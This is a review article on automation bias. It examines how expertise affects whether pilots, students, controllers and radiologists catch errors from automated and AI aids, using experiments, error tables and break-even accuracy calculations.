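# Who over-trusts AI assistants, and how expertise affects the detection of AI errors

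## What over-trust means and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. The term comes from research on aircraft cockpits, and it now also covers people who take advice from artificial intelligence (AI), such as a doctor reading a scan that a computer has marked, a lawyer drafting with a chatbot, or a parent asking about a rash. These systems make mistakes, and often the user is the only person who can catch them. The practical question is who notices these mistakes, and whether experts notice them more often than non-experts.

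Measuring how expertise affects over-trust takes some care, because "trust" and "expertise" each cover several things that don't always occur together, and because a simple count of wrong answers can be misleading.

### Trust, reliance and error

A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a driver follows a satnav onto a visibly flooded road. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when a writer sends a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spellchecker did not underline it. Omission errors are easier to overlook because nothing on the screen prompts a decision.

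*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, so the definition attributes the fault to people no longer seeking and processing information carefully. It fits less well with earlier experiments noted by Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. This effect is sometimes called "looking but not seeing".

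Trust is what a person says or believes about a system, while reliance is whether the person acts on its output. A commuter can call a weather app useless and still leave the umbrella at home because the app shows sun. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared what participants said about relying on an AI with how often they took its recommendations. The correlation was .425, so what they said accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A questionnaire on trust is therefore weak evidence about who accepts an AI's mistakes.

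People over-rely on automated advice when they follow it even though it is wrong, as when a tourist orders the wrong dish because a translation app mangled the menu. They under-rely when they reject advice that is right, as when a driver ignores a correct detour and gets stuck in traffic. Psychologists call a general tendency to reject automated advice algorithm aversion, and it can do as much damage as over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, acted on their own mistaken judgement instead.

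In everyday use, "over-trust" can mean either believing too much in an AI or relying on it too much. Who notices AI errors is best measured by counting accepted errors, which are AI mistakes that users let into their final decisions.

### Skill, seniority and familiarity with AI

Domain expertise is skill in the task itself, such as telling a tumour from harmless tissue on a mammogram. Researchers often use years in the job as a stand-in because they are easy to record, but a radiologist with twenty years' experience may still be mediocre at one type of scan. AI familiarity means experience with AI tools or training about them. The same radiologist may never have used an AI tool, and a computer science student who knows exactly how such a tool fails may be unable to read the scan.

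Studies seldom distinguish between these. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 clinical studies, 34 of which examined expertise. Most of the 34 grouped clinicians by years of experience or level of training, so "expert" in this literature usually means "senior".

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It compared the performance of 140 radiologists with and without AI on 15 chest X-ray tasks. The AI helped some radiologists and hurt others. Years of experience, specialism in chest imaging and experience with AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists it helped, either individually or together. Radiologists' measured skill at the task without AI did not reliably predict this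 either.

That last result depended on accounting for regression to the mean. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of cases without AI will probably do better on a second reading because the bad luck is unlikely to recur, and the improvement is then wrongly attributed to the AI. When Yu and colleagues calculated unaided skill and the AI's effect from the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more from the AI. When they used separate cases, the pattern was no longer statistically significant. Any report that the weakest performers gained most needs the same check.

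Comparing whole groups raises a different problem, because the groups can differ in several ways at once. Kahn and colleagues gave a target-identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and to 702 members of the public. The cadets used the AI's advice more appropriately, with less automation bias and less algorithm aversion. Cadets also get military training and teaching about AI, and they expect to use such systems in combat. Any of these could explain the difference, and the researchers do not claim to settle which.

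### Why skill might protect, and why it might not

A skilled person can often compare the computer's answer with their own. Someone who has already located a fracture in the left wrist will stop when the computer marks the right wrist, while a novice who has no view of the case has nothing to compare the mark with. Skilled people can also recognize an implausible answer before working out the correct one. A pharmacist who has not yet calculated a dose can still see that the one on the screen is ten times too large.

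Research in medicine gives this some support. Of the ten studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues that tested how expertise affected clinicians' decisions, five found that experts followed the AI less often than nonexperts, and the other five found no clear relationship. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. But following the AI less often doesn't necessarily show good judgement, because a clinician who rejects most of its suggestions will avoid many of its mistakes and also lose much of its help.

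Expertise may not prevent over-trust, because knowledge only helps when people use it. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that skilled professionals also accept plausible mistakes when they lack the time to evaluate an output properly. An expert with sixty scans to read before lunch may know enough to catch an error but not apply that knowledge.

Routine can make over-trust worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A specialist who has used a reliable system for five years has had more opportunity to stop checking it than someone who started last week. The mistakes that remain in a good system may also be the hard ones to see. Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become more difficult to detect as AI output becomes more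 convincing.

So reasoning from first principles can't settle the matter. The people hurt more by AI errors are also not necessarily the people who would be better off without the AI.

### The arithmetic of following advice

Let *U* be a person's unaided accuracy, the share of cases they get right with no AI. Let *C* be their accuracy when the AI's advice is correct, *W* their accuracy when its advice is wrong, and *p* the share of cases in which the advice is correct. Then:

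Accuracy with AI = *pC* + (1 − *p*)*W*

The person does better with the AI when this figure is higher than *U*. Solving for *p* gives the break-even accuracy, the share of correct advice above which this particular user gains from the AI:

Break-even accuracy = (*U* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

The formula assumes that people do better with correct advice than with wrong advice (*C* greater than *W*). Here is an example with invented numbers.

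| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy (*U*) | 60% | 85% |
| Accuracy with correct advice (*C*) | 90% | 92% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice (*W*) | 20% | 70% |
| Cost of wrong advice (*U* − *W*) | 40 points | 15 points |
| Break-even accuracy | 57% | 68% |
| Accuracy with an AI that is right 90% of the time | 83% (+23) | 89.8% (+4.8) |
| Accuracy with an AI that is right 60% of the time | 62% (+2) | 83.2% (−1.8) |

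People who are harmed more by each AI error can still benefit more from the AI on average. Wrong advice lowers the novice's accuracy by 40 points and the expert's by 15. Yet with an AI that is right 90% of the time, the novice gains 23 points overall and the expert about 5, because correct advice is common and raises the novice's accuracy from 60% to 90%, while the expert had little room to improve. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, it still helps the novice slightly but makes the expert less accurate.

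With these numbers, the novice's advantage lasts until the AI's accuracy falls to about 52%. Below that, both lose and the novice loses more.

In the review by Jackson and colleagues, nine studies found that AI improved the performance of experts and nonexperts to a similar degree, six found a bigger improvement for nonexperts, and two found a bigger one for experts. The review's explanation for these mixed results is that the benefit depends on how good the clinician is relative to the AI, which is roughly what the formula implies.

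In an experiment, Lyell and colleagues asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe from lists that each included one dangerous medicine. Some lists came with no computer alerts and some with correct alerts. On others, the system failed to flag the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead. The students could always check a reference that gave the right answer, and the researchers told them to do so.

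| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

With these rates, the formula shows that the alerts would help students catch dangerous medicines overall if they worked properly on more than about 41% of lists. This break-even point is fairly low because students without alerts missed half the dangers. For safe medicines it is about 96%, because students rarely withheld one on their own, so the alerts could do little good and a great deal of harm. If both kinds of error count equally, the break-even point is about 67%.

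Engineers have looked for a general figure of this kind. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a threshold of 70–75% reliability, below which an automated aid may be worse than none. That may be a useful rule of thumb, but the prescribing figures show that the threshold can vary widely even within one task and one group of users.

The formula uses one value of *U* for all cases, but an AI may fail mostly on hard ones. If the novice would get only 30% of those right without help, wrong advice lowers accuracy by 10 points, to 20%, rather than by 40. If the AI instead fails on cases that people find easy, wrong advice lowers accuracy by more than the table shows.

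### Following less often, or following better

How often people agree with an AI does not show whether they over-trust it, and lowering that rate does not necessarily improve their decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows why. When an AI is right in two thirds of cases and people follow it in two thirds of cases, their accuracy can range from 33.3%, if they override it only when it is right, to 100%, if they override it only when it is wrong.

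Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalize this distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that the person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information. They divide the gap between the two into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

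The usual way of describing over-reliance can otherwise lead to contradictory conclusions. In the invented example, the AI alone is right 90% of the time, while the novice using it is right 83% of the time, which suggests that the novice relies on it too little. But the same novice ends up wrong in 80% of the cases where the advice is wrong, which looks like relying on it too much. Both descriptions are fair, because the novice has trouble telling good advice from bad.

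A general warning to trust the AI less does not fix that. Suppose it moves the novice halfway back towards working alone, so that *C* falls from 90% to 75% and *W* rises from 20% to 40%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the novice accepts fewer mistakes, but overall accuracy drops from 83% to 71.5%. Counting only accepted errors can therefore make a safeguard look effective even when it lowers overall accuracy.

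### Why the unaided baseline matters

Measuring over-trust requires an unaided baseline, which is how well the same people, or comparable ones, do the task alone. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether a person accepted an error from the AI or would have made it anyway. In a hypothetical study where all the advice is wrong, novices give wrong final answers 80% of the time and experts 30%. If novices would have been wrong in 40% of those cases on their own, and experts in 15%, the advice added 40 points of error for novices and 15 for experts. The difference in its effect is then 25 points, and the raw gap of 50 points overstates how much more gullible novices are. If the cases were hard enough, novices could be wrong 80% of the time even if they ignored the AI completely.

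The prescribing experiment shows how much a comparison with unaided students can change the interpretation of an error rate. Students given wrong alerts missed 77.8% of the dangerous medicines, but students without alerts missed 49.1%, so the alerts account for only part of the misses. For safe medicines, the alerts caused nearly all of the 64.3% error rate.

One way to get a baseline is to have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this step-by-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, used it with 46 people who had to distinguish a cold, influenza and dengue fever from lists of symptoms, and they sort the outcomes as follows:

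| First answer | AI advice | Keeps first answer | Switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

The table leaves out every case in which the person and the AI agree from the start. von Felten and colleagues say that nobody can infer reliance from these cases, since the person may have reached the same answer independently. Raees and Papangelis show that when the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong, the older approach records over-reliance and the newer one records nothing. The choice of approach affects novices most, because their first answers are wrong more often. The older approach counts some of their own mistakes as over-reliance, while the newer one includes only cases where they disagreed with the AI, which may not be typical of their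 work.

Asking for a first answer also has side effects. Von Felten and colleagues noticed that after repeated exposure to the AI, people's answers could change even before they saw its advice, so the baseline can drift. Also, a person who has committed to an answer is in a different position from one who finds the AI's answer already on the screen. Lyell and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing alerts with no alerts across different cases, but they could not tell what any one student would have done unaided on a given case.

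In the Raees and Papangelis review, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or paid online workers, so the research with the most careful measures of over-reliance has rarely tested experts.

### Planted errors and rare ones

Researchers usually plant many errors in the AI's output, because waiting for a good system to fail would take too long. In the prescribing experiment, the alerts were wrong on half of the lists that included them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, warns against applying the results of one mammography experiment directly to practice, because its simulated AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

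*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied how often targets appeared in a labelling task, and people missed a larger share of them when they were rare. In one version, with targets in 10% of cases, people missed more than half of the targets. The task was not to catch an AI's mistakes, so applying the result to AI review is an inference, but a reviewer looking for one bad output in a hundred is in a similar position. Laboratory studies may therefore overestimate how many AI errors people catch at work.

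Studies of paid online workers may also overstate over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis report that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth the effort, and an online worker paid a small fee has less reason to double-check than a doctor with a patient. Which effect is stronger probably varies by workplace.

Average accuracy can hide a rise in over-trust. Suppose the hypothetical expert uses an AI that is right 99% of the time and becomes less vigilant after years of good advice, so that *W*, the expert's accuracy when the AI is wrong, falls from 70% to 30%. Overall accuracy falls only from 91.8% to 91.4%, a change few employers would notice. But in the rare cases where the AI is wrong, its advice now lowers the expert's accuracy by 55 points instead of 15.

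### When the advice is a conversation

These measures suit a system that gives one answer to one question. They are harder to apply to chatbots built on large language models, and Ibrahim and colleagues give three reasons. Influence builds up over many exchanges, so there may be no clear "before" and "after" to compare. A reply can be partly right, and the user may keep some of it and discard the rest. Some questions, such as whether to change careers, may have no correct answer to score against.

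They also suggest recording how much of the model's text survives in the user's final draft and whether the user opens the sources the model cites. These are useful signs of how closely people check, but someone who copies a correct paragraph without reading it has not accepted an error. To count accepted errors in a conversation, researchers need a mistake they can identify beforehand or verify afterwards, such as a false figure in a business case or a citation to a court judgment that does not exist.

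## Pilots and students with faulty cockpit aids

Cockpits are unusually well suited to testing automation bias. An airliner's computers monitor the engines, calculate the route and report faults, while separate instruments show much of the same information. In a simulator, researchers can make the computer give false information while the other instruments remain accurate, so anyone who checks them can find the mistake.

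Airline pilots are also a strong test of whether expertise protects people from accepting a computer's errors. They practise emergencies in simulators throughout their careers and know what each instrument means. If skill in the task were enough protection, pilots should rarely accept such errors.

### False fire warnings

When an engine develops a fault, a pilot using a paper checklist reads each item and looks at the instruments to confirm it. Some electronic checklists sense the aircraft's state and display it beside the item, so the pilot can finish the list without looking anywhere else. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, compared two electronic versions with paper in a simulation involving an engine shutdown. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 75% of the crews with auto-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of the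 pilots with paper checklists.

Later accounts, including a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, describe these crews as shutting down the wrong engine. The wording matters because shutting down an engine is plainly a mistake if it is healthy but may be defensible if it is damaged. Either way, the checklist's format strongly affected what trained crews did.

Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who worked from the checklist with crews who carried out the steps from memory. They concluded that working from memory discourages people from gathering information, just as a checklist does when it displays the system's state for them. This complicates the idea that practice protects pilots from error, because a pilot who has drilled a procedure until it needs no thought can complete it quickly and correctly even when the situation doesn't call for it.

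In an experiment published in 1998, professional pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. One display, the engine indication and crew alerting system, showed engine readings and warning messages. During preparation, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. In flight, the display showed a false fire warning that the other indicators did not support.

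Aviation Today reports that virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, and later accounts say that all of them did. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots also made omission errors at 55% of the opportunities. Later, 67% of the pilots remembered corroborating signs of fire that had not been there. Such false memories make these errors hard to investigate, because a pilot may sincerely report having checked. A pilot who misremembers also can't say whether they accepted the false warning because they never looked at the other instruments, looked but gave them too little weight, or looked without taking in what they showed.

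The experiment had no group of pilots flying without the aid, so it cannot show how many of the omissions the automation caused. This matters less for the false fire warning, since few pilots would shut down an engine for a fire that nothing indicated. The result shows that experienced pilots can accept a serious false warning even when they know how to check it. But the warning was a single dramatic event, and a crew has reason to act fast on a possible fire, so the result is weak evidence of how often pilots would accept a less alarming false warning.

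Expertise may be part of the reason. Experienced people often decide by recognizing a familiar pattern and acting on it, without weighing options. Mosier, in *Myths of ‘Naturalistic’ Decision Making in Aviation*, calls it a myth that expert intuition is sufficient in a highly automated cockpit, where pilots have to combine uncertain cues with very accurate computer data. For example, a fire message fits a pattern that every pilot knows. To discover that it is false, pilots have to stop and compare it with the other readings, but they can recognize the pattern so quickly that they never make the comparison.

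### Eighty students and a hundred events

The missing comparison came from a simpler experiment with 80 undergraduates who were not pilots. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with Mosier and others. The students "flew" eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map.

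Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The other half had only the gauges and the map. The experimenter warned the students with the aid that it was not completely reliable, but that the gauges and map always were. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six, for example by reporting a gauge in the red zone when it was not.

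| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, out of six | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided students' accuracy on these events at 65%, but the averages in the results imply 59%.) Any button press counted as noticing an event, even if it was the wrong button, so the gap reflects whether students were watching the gauges, which were evidently easy enough to watch.

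The 39 students in this analysis followed the wrong directives 65% of the time. Nine followed all six, and only one followed none. In a second experiment with 144 students, the average was lower, at 3.25 out of six (54%).

The aid still helped overall. In the table's averages, students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than the others on the 88 events it handled correctly, and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. Each correct prompt therefore raised a student's accuracy by about 13 points, and each fault lowered it by about 52. That puts the break-even accuracy introduced earlier at about 80%, and the aid was right on 88% of events.

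The students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives were right. The true figure was about 94% for both. Together, their estimates imply an aid that fails on about a third of events, which would put it below the break-even point. On average, then, the students underestimated the aid's reliability and still followed most of its wrong directives, so believing that a system is unreliable evidently doesn't guarantee that a person will check it.

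Beliefs about the aid did matter to some extent in Skitka's comparison of individual students. Those who thought the aid made them more accurate followed more wrong directives (a correlation of .59), and so did those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map (.66). Students who thought the aid gave more bad directives made fewer errors of both kinds. The correlations printed in the report support this more intuitive reading, although its text describes the result the opposite way, as if the students who considered the aid most reliable had made the fewest errors.

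The link with responsibility fits an explanation that Aviation Today draws from this research. People tend to put in less effort when they share a task with others, which psychologists call social loafing, and they may treat a computer as one of those others. A correlation can't establish this, though. Students filled in the questionnaire after the flights, and those who had relied heavily on the aid may have concluded from their own behaviour that it was in charge.

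The pilots' and students' results can't show whether experts do worse, because the two groups did different tasks. The pilots had an omission rate of 55%, against 41% for the students, and virtually all the pilots were fooled by the false fire. But they flew a realistic simulator with complex displays and faced different faults, while the students watched four gauges and a map.

### Pilots compared with non-pilots

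Singh and colleagues compared pilots with non-pilots in 1998. Pilots caught more automation failures, but both groups became complacent. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than the situation requires, usually because it has worked well so far.

This is the most direct evidence from aviation on expertise. Skilled people caught more failures, but their skill didn't stop their monitoring from getting worse. A study that didn't also test pilots without the aid could therefore make them look resistant to complacency when they were simply better at the task to begin with.

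Other experiments tested only qualified people, to see whether they monitor less well with an aid than without one. In 2001, Galster and Parasuraman tested private pilots with instrument ratings, which qualify them to fly when they can't see outside. The pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with an engine alerting system than when they monitored the engines themselves. The omission effect that Skitka measured in students using a joystick therefore also occurs in licensed pilots using a realistic cockpit system.

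Air traffic controllers can also over-trust automated aids. Controllers watch radar for aircraft on converging paths, and an aid can warn them of a conflict in advance. In 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced controllers an aid that at one point failed to warn of a conflict. Fewer controllers spotted it than when they worked without the aid. Eye tracking showed that those who missed it had looked at the radar display less. In this case, at least, people missed the problem partly because they did not look, and skill in reading a radar screen can't fix that.

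Automation does not always have this effect on experienced people. Twenty airline pilots flew a moving simulator both by hand and on autopilot. When flying by hand, they noticed a gradual build-up of ice slightly sooner, though the difference was only marginally significant, and they noticed a gradually failing engine no sooner. A pilot flying by hand can feel some faults through the controls, so any advantage may come partly from having more information rather than paying more attention.

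Pilots with more experience of automated aircraft tend to view the automation more favourably, whereas those with more total flight hours are more likely to say that it does not reduce their workload. A captain with 15,000 hours, mostly in older aircraft, and a first officer with 3,000 hours in a modern jet could therefore bring opposite expectations to the same warning. These findings concern attitudes, which can match behaviour only loosely, as the student experiment showed. Still, a study that sorts pilots by total hours alone may mix people who distrust automation with people who have grown comfortable with it.

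### Advice about ice

In the engine-fire experiment, pilots could have worked out the right answer from instruments they understood well. Icing can be harder because the pilot may not know what is wrong. Ice on the wings can cause a stall, in which the wings stop producing enough lift, and pilots usually recover by lowering the nose and adding power. Ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, can also make the nose drop suddenly, but then the pilot has to pull back and generally reduce the flaps. Using the wrong recovery makes the situation worse.

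In 2001, Sarter and Schroeder tested two kinds of computer support for pilots dealing with in-flight icing. A status display showed where the ice was, and a command display showed what to do about it. Both helped when the information was accurate, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than pilots with no aid.

The harm was greatest with the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Pilots who are told only that there is ice on the tail still have to choose a response, which gives them a chance to notice that something doesn't fit, whereas a command removes the need to choose. Pilots who have rarely dealt with tailplane icing also have no strong expectation to check the display against.

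This shows more precisely what expertise can do than a comparison of pilots with non-pilots. All the participants were pilots, but they knew some conditions better than others, and wrong advice did more harm where they knew less. A qualified professional can be close to a novice in a rare emergency, which is also when a decision aid is most attractive.

### When not checking is reasonable

The psychologist Neville Moray objected to the idea of complacency as researchers were using it. An operator cannot watch everything at once, so a sensible one rarely checks a system that almost never fails and spends the time on things that change more often. They will sometimes miss a failure that happens between checks. Even an ideal observer would miss some failures this way, so missing one doesn't prove that the operator was careless.

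Suppose an aid is wrong once in every 1,000 warnings and each warning takes five seconds to check. Someone who checks every warning spends 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, for each error caught. That time is well spent if the error would shut down a healthy engine, but not if it would delay a routine radio call by a few seconds, especially if the checks take attention away from flying. The right amount of checking depends on how often the aid fails, how much harm a failure does, how likely a check is to catch it and what else the person could be doing.

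Missed failures alone are therefore not enough to diagnose complacency. Researchers have to work out how often a person should check, measure how often they do, and show that they check too little. Eye tracking shows that the controllers who missed the conflict looked at the radar less, but whether they looked too little depends on what they were doing instead and how often the aid could be expected to fail.

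Moray's objection is weaker against the student experiment, which shows roughly how much checking would have interfered with the rest of the task. Students without the aid watched every gauge and caught 97% of the critical events, yet their tracking was not significantly worse than that of students with the aid, and they did not find the task harder. Following the aid without checking was therefore a poor strategy, because students with the aid could apparently have kept watching the gauges with little extra difficulty or loss in tracking. They had also heard in advance that the aid would make mistakes, and it made one on about every eighth event.

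The pilots' response to the false fire also looks like a real failure to check by their own standard. They agreed that a message alone should not lead to a shutdown, and they knew of five other indicators. But false warnings are much rarer on ordinary flights than in the simulator, so a pilot who checks less in the air may be making a reasonable adjustment.

Moray's argument also implies that experts should check the same aid more often than novices. A skilled pilot can check an engine warning faster than a beginner and is more likely to interpret the readings correctly. If the two check equally often, the expert is falling further short of the sensible amount of checking. However, long experience with a good system justifies less checking, because it gives the expert sound reasons to believe that the next warning will be right too.

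### Pilots with AI assistants

The older cockpit aids announced faults or issued short commands. Newer experimental systems use AI to support broader decisions, such as where to land when a flight can't reach its destination. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) studied how 32 professional pilots make these decisions. Pilots have to weigh runway conditions, weather, fuel and the nature of the emergency, often with limited time.

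Pilots used one of four versions of a tablet-style display. One recommended up to three airports once an emergency had begun, and marked any criteria that an airport barely met or failed. Another pointed out possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight, but made no recommendations. A combined version gave these hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency. The baseline version had no AI.

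The hints are based on the idea that a recommendation encourages pilots to reason backwards, starting with the suggested airport and looking for reasons it might be acceptable. A pilot who already knows the surrounding airports can instead reason forward from the facts. Zhang and colleagues found that continuous hints helped pilots think beyond what the system covered, and that pilots decided faster when they had both hints and recommendations, although their forward reasoning could still be interrupted. If this explanation is right, whether experts use their knowledge depends partly on when they receive advice, which would help explain why knowledgeable pilots shut down an engine on the basis of one message.

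The study compares kinds of support only among professionals, so it can't show whether experience makes pilots better at rejecting a bad recommendation. Zhang and colleagues also note that almost all the research they discuss on AI recommendations tested lay people on simple, artificial tasks, which leaves few results to compare with theirs.

In a more recent experiment, the German Aerospace Centre tested a digital assistant with 21 commercial pilots between 29 September and 30 October 2025, as part of a European Union project called JARVIS. The assistant followed radio instructions during taxiing and take-off, supported decisions during cruise and helped prepare for landing, according to *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* from CORDIS, the EU's research news service. Each pilot flew three situations twice, once with the assistant and once without.

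Researchers recorded where the pilots looked, what strategic decisions they made and how much they trusted the assistant. The design is useful for studying reliance because it includes an unaided baseline for each pilot and can show whether pilots who report trusting the assistant also look less at the other instruments. However, CORDIS describes a comparison between flying with and without help, not between senior and junior pilots. To measure how often pilots accept errors, researchers would also need to know how they respond when the assistant is wrong.

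The German Aerospace Centre intends the results to show how far such an assistant could support flights with only one pilot at the controls for part or all of the journey. That pilot would have no colleague beside them to question a false warning, although in Skitka's second experiment pairs of students accepted about as many wrong directives as students working alone.

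## Radiologists shown wrong computer readings

A radiologist who doubts a computer's reading of a scan often has only the scan itself to check, unlike a pilot, who can check a fire warning against another instrument. Checking the computer then means reading the image again, and someone who reads it poorly has little chance of finding the mistake.

Radiology also allows a more direct test of expertise than aviation, because radiologists train in well-defined stages and researchers can show people at each stage the same scans and the same wrong advice. In these experiments, senior readers resist a computer's false alarms much better than junior readers do. But very experienced readers often miss the cancers that the computer misses, including some they would have found alone.

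### Wrong scores on mammograms

Radiologists sum up a mammogram, which is an X-ray of the breast, on a scale called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System).

| Category | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing abnormal | Routine screening |
| 2 | A harmless finding | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably harmless | Another scan in a few months |
| 4 | Suspicious | Biopsy |
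| 5 | Very likely cancer | Biopsy |

The full scale also has a 0 for incomplete examinations and a 6 for cancers already confirmed by biopsy. Confusing a 1 with a 2 changes little, but confusing a 3 with a 4 changes whether a woman has a biopsy now or waits months for another scan.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on this scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

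| Mammograms rated correctly | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced readers | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced readers | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced readers | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. Most of this advantage appeared at the highest level of experience, since moderately experienced readers did only five percentage points better than inexperienced ones.

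The very experienced readers seem to have been better at telling the computer's good suggestions from its bad ones. If they had only been more suspicious of the computer, they should have rejected more of its good suggestions too, but they rejected about 18% of them, compared with about 20% for inexperienced readers.

Less experienced readers were also more biased towards suggestions that were too high, which can lead to unnecessary biopsies. On the researchers' measure of this bias, inexperienced readers averaged 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2.

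The experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, not reading with AI to reading without it. The 19.8% figure therefore reflects both the bad advice and the difficulty of the mammograms. If inexperienced readers would have rated half of those mammograms correctly on their own, the advice lowered their accuracy by about 30 percentage points, but if they would have rated only a quarter correctly, it lowered their accuracy by about five.

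The high error rate also widens the gap in overall accuracy between the groups. In the main set of 40, where 70% of the suggestions were right, overall accuracy works out from the table to about 62% for inexperienced readers and 71% for very experienced ones. If 95% of the suggestions had been right and the readers had responded in the same way, the figures would be about 77% and 80%. Sánchez adds that the readings had no clinical consequences, so the radiologists had less at stake than they would at work.

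### False alarms on brain scans

A later experiment included the missing comparison with unaided reading. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed, in 20 magnetic resonance scans of the arteries in the brain. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI product and once without.

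On ten of the scans, the AI product had raised at least one false alarm by marking a normal feature, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm. The product had really made these mistakes, but the researchers selected the scans so that half would have a false alarm. Before starting, the readers saw five examples in which the product had correctly found an aneurysm.

Three readers were trainees with 6 to 12 months of experience in brain imaging, three were qualified radiologists and three were qualified specialists in brain imaging. They rated each section of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). The table shows how often they gave the lowest rating to the places the AI had wrongly marked.

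| "Certainly no aneurysm" | Without AI | With the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced readers | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced readers | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced readers | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The groups were almost equally confident about these places without the AI, so the trainees were not more suspicious to begin with. The false alarms also led trainees to ask for more follow-up scans, 21 with the AI compared with 9 without it. Specialists asked for 6 with the AI and 8 without it.

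The same product also helped trainees find more aneurysms. They found 69% alone and all of them with the AI. The specialists, who had little room to improve, went from 94% to 97%. A hospital that withheld the AI from trainees because of the false alarms would also lose these extra detections.

Only three people took part at each level, so the specialists' steadiness could partly reflect who they happened to be. The answer key may also favour senior readers, because two senior specialists decided which alarms were false, and a reader trained to judge borderline cases as they do would tend to score well. The two specialists relied on the same type of scan that the readers saw, and only one of the 20 cases had a catheter angiogram, the more definitive test.

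Radiologists can also dismiss a false alarm more easily in an experiment than in a hospital. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to follow up an AI alarm they doubted. An AI's mistake can therefore affect a patient even when an expert recognizes it.

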